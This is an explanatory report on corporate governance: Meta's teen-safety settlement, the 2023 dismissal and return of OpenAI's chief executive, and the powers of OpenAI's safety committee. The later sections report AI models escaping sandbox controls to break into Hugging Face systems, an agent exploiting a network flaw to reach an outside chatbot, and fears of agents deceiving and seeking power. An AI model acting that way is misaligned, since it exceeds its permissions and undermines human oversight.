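The last of these imposes, for minors, the ban on filters that Stewart and her colleagues had argued for inside the company and Zuckerberg rejected in April 2020. The states won it more than six years after he rejected it, and adults can still use the filters.

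Bansal and Hendrix add that within a year Meta must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a set degree of accuracy. Without that, many of the limits would protect only teenagers who gave their real age. Some critics wanted the settlement to go further. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that it does not address infinite scroll, which keeps showing new posts as long as a user keeps swiping.

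An independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of attorneys general must both approve, will check whether Meta complies. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and internal documents and can take concerns straight to the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but it does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. The states apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents may never see them.

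Meta argues, with some reason, that teenagers move between dozens of apps, so strict limits on Instagram alone might send them to TikTok. If its rivals accept equivalent rules, Meta must pay a further $5 billion, lengthen the nighttime block and tighten the daily limit. Behar writes that the safeguards for teenagers will never take effect if YouTube and TikTok refuse. Bansal and Hendrix, who cite the agreement itself, describe only the stricter version as conditional, and their account is probably more reliable.

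### Whether anyone else now decides

The states took some decisions away from Zuckerberg. He can no longer bring back surgery filters for minors, even if he finds the evidence against them weak, and an auditor who answers partly to the states will check that Meta complies. That is more than Meta's directors, its Oversight Board or its outside shareholders had achieved. But it took lawsuits by most of the country's attorneys general, and the limits apply to features that teenagers had already used for years.

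Zuckerberg or someone he appoints still decides whether Meta releases its next product. The limits Smalley lists mostly concern how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram, and none requires outside approval before Meta releases a new kind of chatbot. The privacy committee can ask questions about such a chatbot, and the board can advise against releasing it.

A large payment might make Mark Zuckerberg more cautious even if he kept all his powers. Hong (2026), in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement*, calculates that the full amount is 1.17% of Meta's market value and notes that Meta will pay it over a decade. Spread evenly, that would be $1.71 billion a year, about 2% of Meta's 2025 operating income. A company can absorb such a cost if the product that caused it earns enough. But thousands of other claims are pending, and each new set of internal documents may help the next plaintiff.

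Zuckerberg also bears only part of the cost. He owns about 13.5% of the shares, so he would lose roughly $2.3 billion of the $17.1 billion. The other shareholders, who could not have outvoted him, would lose $14.8 billion. Defenders of the share structure can reply that no other individual at Meta loses nearly as much when he is wrong. That gives him a strong reason to avoid expensive mistakes, but a weaker one to avoid harm that never reaches a court.

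Behar thinks the remedy is one vote per share. Equal votes would let other shareholders replace the board, and directors who no longer owed their seats to Zuckerberg might ask harder questions about a chatbot for teenagers. The votes in May suggest that those shareholders would keep him in office, at least while Meta does well. Shareholders may also lose their main way of raising the issue. Behar reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has begun a proceeding to repeal the rule that lets them put such proposals to a vote.

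## OpenAI in 2023: a board dismisses its chief executive and has to take him back

Directors who dismissed Mark Zuckerberg at Meta could expect him to vote them out, but neither Sam Altman nor OpenAI's investors had the votes to do that at OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on November 17. Within five days they agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Much of the detail became public only through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that reached trial in 2026.

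### A board that investors could not replace

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo people at most work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital. Investors and employees could take stakes in a new for-profit arm, but they accepted a cap on their returns and agreed that the nonprofit's board would govern the for-profit, according to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*.

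Microsoft was OpenAI's most important investor. It put in $1 billion, then $2 billion, and in 2023 agreed to invest another $10 billion, according to a court filing quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). It received a large share of any future profits but no seat on the board.

The nonprofit had no shareholders to elect its directors. A majority of the directors could add or remove members, as *Non-profit motives* explains, so the board chose its own successors. Its main duty was to humanity, and Confino (2023) points out that Microsoft could not direct it. The board was therefore a guardian of the mission with the power to dismiss the chief executive. Altman presented this as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he said in a June 2023 interview, which Guest and Meaker (2023) recall in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of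 the AI Apocalypse*.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had helped found OpenAI. The other three were independent directors without shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

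Removing Altman took four votes, so everyone except him and Brockman had to agree. Earlier that year it would have taken five, because the board had nine members until three left. Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, but had waited for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam."

That majority might not have lasted. Toner testified that Altman had helped deadlock the board over adding an expert on AI safety, and that his own candidates tended to come from commercial startups. In April 2023 Altman suggested that D'Angelo leave because of a conflict of interest, since Quora had a product that used AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. But the directors had agreed that only close involvement with a company training rival models would disqualify someone. Toner thought Altman and Brockman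 were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively.

Altman also proposed a campaign contribution of several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd, a former director whom he expected to return to the board. He dropped the idea after D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner objected.

Toner's seat came into question in October 2023, after she published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever thought the article was close to inappropriate for a director and at one point supported removing her. McCauley testified that Altman had falsely claimed that she also thought Toner should go. If Toner and D'Angelo had both left without replacements, the remaining four directors could have split evenly over Altman, so the directors who distrusted him had a reason to act soon.

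### What the directors learned about releases

Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competing AI business, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the nonprofit's mission. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that his lawyers used the 2023 dismissal to argue that even OpenAI's board had not trusted Altman. The trial therefore produced sworn testimony about what the directors knew.

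*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports that Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, then also a director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before the launch.

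OpenAI first offered ChatGPT as a research preview, so its managers may not have thought the launch needed the board's attention. But the directors were supposed to protect the public as well as the company, and they had no chance to ask about ChatGPT before it became OpenAI's best-known product.

Three other episodes involved the Deployment Safety Board, an internal OpenAI group whose job in 2023 was to review risky releases. In one, Microsoft released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the group had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the model did not present a huge risk, but she objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful," TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports. McCauley faulted Altman for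 not telling the board about the India test.

Altman had also told directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. McCauley confirmed that this was one of the incidents that led to Altman's dismissal.

The third episode concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced less than two weeks before it dismissed Altman. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, the head of the legal department, and found his account and Altman's "were not the same thing." McCauley also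 testified that Altman had misrepresented the department's view, and said the directors had seen screenshots.

Murati's evidence about this is better than the directors' because she had spoken to both men. Altman and Kwon may still have misunderstood each other, and Murati herself called the difference a "misalignment." Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy, Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati and had never asked Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this."

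The directors also learned that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in other companies. D'Angelo had been asking how the fund worked after hearing questions about it at a dinner. Toner said the directors were concerned because Altman had not disclosed his stake, although he sat on the board as someone with no financial interest in OpenAI.

Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). OpenAI called the lawsuit sour grapes from a competitor. Its lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion," OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's company xAI. That comparison, even if accurate, does not address the claim that Altman misinformed his board.

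Many of the witnesses had something at stake. Murati now runs a rival AI company. Sutskever has one too, but when he testified he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Altman was defending his job as well as his reputation, since Musk wanted the court to remove him. The messages and documents from 2023 are therefore especially useful, although most of them also come from people who had taken a side.

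### From the memo to Altman's return

Toner testified that the dismissal began with Sutskever, who came to her with concerns about Altman. The independent directors then asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, and he wrote a 52-page memo, getting most or all of the screenshots from Murati. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

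Sutskever sent the memo to the three independent directors by disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because "he would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear." The memo suggested people for the directors to interview. Sutskever had not spoken to several of them himself, and could not recall the directors discussing whether to do so.

In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026) reports that the four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday, November 16. They told Altman on Friday, only minutes before it took effect. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board," which had made the directors' job harder. The company gave no examples. It named Murati interim chief executive and predicted a "seamless transition." The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected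 him to keep working at OpenAI. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed.

Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, and the directors discussed it with him. According to Sutskever, the directors also held a call with Anthropic about a merger that would put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He opposed the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive." The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

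On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Murati tried to rehire them. That night the directors instead chose Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming service Twitch. They said in a statement that they stood by their decision, but Murati wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she was "not putting [her] name on this." At about 2:30 a.m. on Monday, Altman texted her to ask whether things looked good or bad, and she answered that they were "directionally very bad."

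Later on Monday Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman, and Nadella offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. About 750 of some 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman unless the board resigned. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had signed the dismissal four days earlier, also signed.

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday, November 21. Altman returned as chief executive but did not yet rejoin the board. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair of a new board. Its other members were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only previous director to stay on.

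### Why the dismissal failed

The directors kept their legal power throughout. Even after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were three of the four remaining directors and could have refused to resign. But the employees could quit, which would have left the board with very little to govern.

At first, the directors gave employees almost no reason to support them. Their phrase "not consistently candid" could have meant anything from fraud to a minor omission. Employees who had worked with Altman for years had to choose between him and directors many of them hardly knew. Even the interim chief executives the directors chose were unconvinced. Murati pressed the board for a fuller justification, and Shear threatened to resign unless he saw evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

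Murati had supplied much of the evidence and was the natural person to explain it to the staff. The directors chose her to replace Altman without making sure that she would defend their decision. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner said Murati was waiting to see who would prevail and did not realize that her own support would help legitimize the decision.

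Murati says she had complained about how Altman managed people but had still wanted him to be chief executive. After the dismissal she feared that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart." The directors seem to have treated her complaints as a sign that she would support his dismissal.

Employees also had money at stake. Investors were preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal threatened that sale. In a text message to Altman and Nadella, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, put the cost of buying out employees' shares at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's. The $25 billion averages about $32 million each for 770 people, although the actual holdings must have been very unequal. A signature on the letter was therefore weak evidence that an employee thought Altman honest. Many probably signed because they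 admired him, wanted to protect their shares, and saw that nearly all their colleagues were signing.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to quit credible because it let them leave together and keep working for Altman. Without the offer, those who quit would have given up their shares and scattered to different companies. According to the filing by Musk's lawyers, Microsoft also had rights to all of OpenAI's technology short of AGI, and it already supplied computing power. The employees could have continued much the same research at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors would have had no authority over it.

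Nobody knows how many employees would have left for Microsoft, because the directors gave in before anyone could test the threat. Microsoft would have had to hire almost a whole company at once, and either replace up to $29 billion in shares or persuade people to accept less. In a message to staff published on his return, Altman wrote, "We didn't lose a single employee" (Altman and Taylor, *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*).

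The prospect of OpenAI's collapse frightened some of the directors less than it would have frightened an ordinary board. When executives told them that the company would collapse without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it could be consistent. She was right in principle, because a nonprofit set up to make AI benefit humanity has no duty to keep a dangerous company alive. But GPT-4 Turbo was not an emergency, and her remark was bound to alarm people whose jobs depended on OpenAI. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he did not think these were extreme enough. He testified that he withdrew his support for the dismissal "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed."

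The board was supposed to have the power to fire Altman. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity, told Guest and Meaker.

### What better preparation could have changed

The directors had the most control over how they explained the dismissal. They could have published two or three specific examples, such as the conflicting accounts of whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. They would first have had to interview Kwon and others, which would have shown whether the examples were accurate. Some employees would still have sided with Altman, but they would have had to decide whether such conduct was acceptable. However, Altman could probably have guessed who had supplied the examples.

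Lining up a successor also required only planning. The directors could have asked Murati before the vote whether she would defend the dismissal in front of the staff. If she had refused, they could have looked for someone else or waited, instead of learning in public that she wouldn't defend it. At least two outsiders reportedly turned the job down that weekend. A candidate with a month to study the evidence might have accepted, though few people could have matched Altman's standing with employees and investors.

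If the directors had waited until the share sale closed, employees would have had less to lose from Altman's dismissal. But employees would still have owned many shares whose value seemed to depend on him, an example of key-person risk. Waiting would also have given him more time to discover the plan.

Microsoft was the board's hardest problem. The directors could have told Nadella in advance and tried to negotiate terms for a transition, but he might have warned Altman. They could not have stopped Microsoft from hiring OpenAI's employees, and California law generally lets employees join a competitor. A company that wants its board to be able to dismiss the chief executive needs to consider this when it signs contracts with its main investor and supplier, long before any dispute.

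Secrecy made each of these steps harder. The directors needed all four votes, so Altman could keep his job by winning over one of them. Every conversation with a witness, a candidate or an investor made him more likely to hear of the plan. Sutskever had some reason to fear a leak, but the secrecy also kept him from learning how employees would react. He had not expected them "to feel strongly either way." In his deposition he called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

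The directors could have taken less drastic steps than firing Altman. They could have required written approval from the Deployment Safety Board before each major release and told its members to report to the directors themselves. They could have suspended Altman while outside lawyers investigated. Any of these steps might have provoked a smaller revolt, or none. But new reporting rules would have worked poorly if Altman was as unreliable as the directors believed, and a suspension could have led to the same weekend of pressure to reinstate him.

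Better preparation would probably have won the directors more time and some staff support, but it is less clear that it would have kept Altman out. With specific evidence and a credible successor, the board might have kept a few hundred employees instead of a few dozen, and Microsoft might have preferred to wait. But the directors would still have depended on an investor that favored Altman and on employees who expected him to make them rich.

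### The dispute over the cause

As part of the deal for his return, Altman agreed to an independent review. Taylor and Summers oversaw it and chose the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and collected more than 30,000 documents. The review took about three months. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report.

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted because of a "breakdown in trust" with Altman. According to the summary, they did not act out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors and customers. WilmerHale accepted that the board's announcement had stated its reasons accurately. It also found that the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require them to. It criticized them for acting quickly, without warning key partners, investigating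 fully, or letting Altman respond.

Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith but had not foreseen the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). He called the episode "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman."

Toner and McCauley did not consider the matter settled. "Deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable," they wrote in a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). McCauley later testified that she had doubted Taylor's impartiality because Altman had once proposed him as a director and the two had long known each other. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence. Without the full report, outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed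 the evidence.

Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related." She had been complaining about Altman since at least September 2022, when she wrote that constant panic about projects and people caused "chaos and churn." She said Altman told different people opposite things and undermined her in her job. But she also gave the clearest testimony that he had misdescribed the rules for a safety review.

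McCauley's testimony makes safety look more important than WilmerHale's summary does. A lawyer listed six incidents, and she confirmed that each had contributed to the dismissal or deepened the directors' concerns. Four involved releases: the launch of ChatGPT, the test in India, the GPT-4 enhancements and GPT-4 Turbo. The other two were Altman's alleged misstatement about Toner and the failure to appoint independent directors and a safety expert. Her answers were short and the lawyer had chosen the wording, so they do not show how much weight the directors gave each incident.

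The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. The directors thought they could no longer believe Altman when he told them whether anyone had checked GPT-4 Turbo's safety, though they apparently did not think it would injure anyone. McCauley told the court that the board had lost confidence that what it heard allowed it "to make decisions in an informed way." Trust had broken down, as WilmerHale found, but some of the lost trust concerned safety.

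David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, argued at the trial that no board should accept a chief executive who skips a required safety review and misleads others about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was an expert witness for Musk, who had paid him at least $300,000, and Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume the allegations were true (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). His argument still answers a common defense of Altman, that none of these releases caused a disaster. Directors have little reason to expect a company that skips reviews of harmless products to carry them out when a product is dangerous.

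The trial did not settle whether Altman had lied to Murati or his directors. On May 18, 2026, the jury found for OpenAI and Altman because Musk had sued too late, so it did not need to decide that question. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk had sought $150 billion. In November 2026, three years after the dismissal, Stokel-Walker still described what had happened inside the board as contested.

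### The board after Altman's return

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, created new board committees and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report misconduct. The hotline could help directors learn of a skipped review from someone other than the chief executive.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, had received almost no warning of the dismissal. It then gained a nonvoting observer on the board, who could not block decisions but could make it harder for directors to surprise Microsoft again.

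Campbell worried that the new directors had less experience with AI safety than the people they replaced. She left OpenAI at the end of 2024, after it dissolved the team she worked on. None of the changes the board announced in March 2024 gave it a specific procedure for halting a release. OpenAI formally adopted one when it restructured in 2025.

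## OpenAI since 2025: a committee that can halt a release

In 2023 OpenAI's directors had one strong power over Sam Altman, which was to dismiss him. They used it and had to take him back within five days. Since October 2025 the nonprofit that controls OpenAI has also had a narrower power. Its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can order the company to halt a model's release without dismissing Altman. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused training and shelved a model it had planned to release. But by September Altman was calling for a slowdown himself, so these decisions are a weak test of whether the committee could stop him.

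### From test results to a release

The main rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

A model reaches the framework's High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and must also have them during development if the model is Critical.

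Suppose a new model is good at hacking. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that it needs closer study, perhaps by outside experts. If the model has crossed the High threshold, staff write a second report on the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and the remaining risk. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes better ones.

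The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who can reject it and makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The chief executive or delegate also appoints the SAG's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster."

The SAG should know far more about a model than OpenAI's wellbeing council knew about erotic chat, but it has no more power to refuse. Its members serve one-year terms, so a chief executive who dislikes their advice can wait for their terms to end and appoint others. Meta needs a board committee's consent to remove the officers who run its privacy program, but OpenAI's framework gives the SAG's members no similar protection.

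The rules do address one problem from 2023, when Altman allegedly told Mira Murati that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from a safety review. The SAG now makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, which would make a false claim about a review easier to catch.

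OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the competitor's. Restraint protects the public less once a rival shows none, but the rule also lets the least careful developer influence how careful OpenAI is.

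Many harmful products would never reach the SAG under these rules. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, and it also handles emotional wellbeing outside the framework. The erotic chat feature that worried the wellbeing council would probably not have been covered, no matter how many users became dependent on it.

The April 2025 version still appears to be in force. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. The SAG reviews proposed changes, but the chief executive or a delegate approves them, as with releases. A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal requirements such as the European Union's AI Act.

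OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, 2026, adds a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to the public. The SAG may examine the decisions at each stage and the SSC oversees them, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The earlier review matters because staff use a new model on OpenAI's own code and internal messages before any customer sees it. A day after OpenAI published the document, Stokel-Walker still described the final decision as Altman's or a delegate's.

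### The agreements with two attorneys general

The SSC's strongest power comes from outside the framework, from conditions OpenAI accepted when it restructured in October 2025. The restructuring made OpenAI's commercial arm a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and agreed not to oppose it in return for the conditions.

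Under the memorandum with California, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, although Stokel-Walker reports that it owns only 26% of the business. Like Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, the Foundation has far more control than its ownership alone would give it, but it is a charity with a public mission.

The memorandum also lets the SSC require changes to safety procedures or halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Without that provision, a chief executive could get around the committee by approving looser thresholds that the model would meet.

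The framework, which is six months older, describes a weaker committee. Under it, the SSC can review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI could use the rewrite to update the framework, so that employees who read it learn that the committee can halt a release.

The attorneys general are the natural people to enforce these commitments, because OpenAI made the commitments to them and they supervise charities on the public's behalf. An employee or customer who thought OpenAI had ignored the SSC would probably have to persuade one of them to act, because American courts seldom let members of the public sue over how a charity is run. An attorney general also has to learn of a violation before acting on it. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well such companies are governed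 because "they're not required to make very much public."

Altman can approve a new framework, but he should not be able to change an agreement with a state on his own. The state would have to agree, which it could do. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, expects that OpenAI might ask the states for changes if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

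If Altman ignored an order from the SSC, the Foundation could replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him. That would repeat the confrontation the board lost in 2023, but the SSC would be in a stronger position than that board was. It could point to specific test results, and employees have less reason to threaten to quit over a three-month delay to one model than over the loss of a chief executive they admire. Altman would also have to defend breaking a promise to two states.

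### Who sits on the committee

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. This helps them learn about products early, and they don't have to persuade a separate group of directors to carry out their decisions. But it also means that the people who are supposed to restrain the company for the charity's sake help to run it. To stop a product they had already approved as company directors, they would have to reverse their own decision.

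Aprill thinks the 2025 settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business. But she has doubts about the shared directors. With so much money at stake, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Even a director who wants no money personally can have a financial reason not to halt a model. If halting it reduced the company's value by $10 billion, the Foundation's 26% stake would be worth $2.6 billion less, and the Foundation could otherwise have spent that money on its charitable work. The directors would have to weigh that visible loss against a harm that might never happen.

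The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can hear about plans early without being responsible for the company's commercial decisions. Neither man would have to overrule his own vote as a company director to halt a release.

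Christiano (2026) explained his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thinks AI systems may soon do AI research without human help, which could make them improve very quickly. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can. He fears this could lead the agents to deceive people and seek power, and he thinks recent incidents make this more than a theoretical worry. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates.

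He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make this risk acceptable. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly, including by slowing development when necessary. He called his decision "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices and asked the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." His views seem to make him more likely than most directors to vote for a halt, but he still has to persuade other members of the committee.

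### Two pauses and a shelved model

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Constantin reports, citing chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, that OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞. The SSC's power to halt a release therefore could not have prevented the incident. The committee could have helped only by using its broader power to require better safety procedures beforehand.

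On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. On August 18 it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these decisions only to "we" and does not mention the SSC.

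The episode also shows how much judgement the framework leaves to management. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August the company kept many Astra projects paused but let some training and testing continue under its strictest security rules. That is consistent with the framework if those rules were adequate safeguards. Altman or his delegate would make that judgement on the SAG's advice.

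In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached that threshold. The company had announced the rewrite of the framework two weeks earlier and apparently had not finished it.

The second pause began on September 20. An AI agent in a training exercise had exploited a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added new barriers. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also links the pause to agents' unexpected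 activity on government websites.

The people closest to a training job can stop it faster than any committee. In August OpenAI told its safety, security and research teams to pause a job if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert. In September stopping the job took much longer, so staff either treated the alert as less serious or missed that target. OpenAI has since built a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

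On September 28 OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorized behavior. This is the closest of the three cases to a release veto, because OpenAI was about to offer the model to customers.

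Jain may have made the decision, recommended it, or only explained it. The framework gave the final decision to Altman or his delegate. Beaumont credits the company and its researchers and does not mention the SSC. The committee might have privately pressed for the delay, but these accounts do not establish that it did, or that it has ever formally ordered a halt.

An unused veto can still have an effect. If executives expect the SSC to reject a model, they may withdraw it themselves, and outsiders would see only a management decision. Executives could also withdraw a model because of their own concerns, and OpenAI had many reasons for concern in September. Its agents had broken into other organizations' systems, its models had become more dangerous, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

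The SSC would face a harder test if Altman wanted to release a model against its wishes, especially if a competitor had just released something similar. OpenAI would risk losing customers by waiting, and management could cite the rule that lets it relax safeguards in response to a rival. The committee could still halt the release, because its power does not depend on the company's thresholds.

### What the committee and outsiders can learn

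The SSC can demand reports, but like most boards it gets much of its information from the people it supervises. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If OpenAI did weaken the team, the SAG and the SSC would have less evidence to justify refusing a release.

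Employees can give the committee another view if they feel safe doing so. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who then wrote to the SSC, the SAG and another advisory body. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the abrupt dismissals made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside safety groups.

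They deny leaking information to the press and say their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. Wang had access to an executive's email, which she says was left over from recruiting work. She says she had asked IT to remove the access, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

The letter gives only the researchers' side, and OpenAI may have had good grounds to dismiss them. But if the rules on outside contacts were as unclear as they say, other employees could reasonably decide it was safer to say nothing. Balesni also says he had discussed his work with board members, so at least some directors had been hearing from safety staff directly. The SSC could protect that direct contact by meeting researchers without managers present, as Meta's privacy committee does with its outside assessor.

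Better records during training would also give the SSC something specific to question before a model was finished, when changing course would be easier. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the evidence for safety before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It called a full "safety case," like those in aviation or nuclear power, an aspiration for now.

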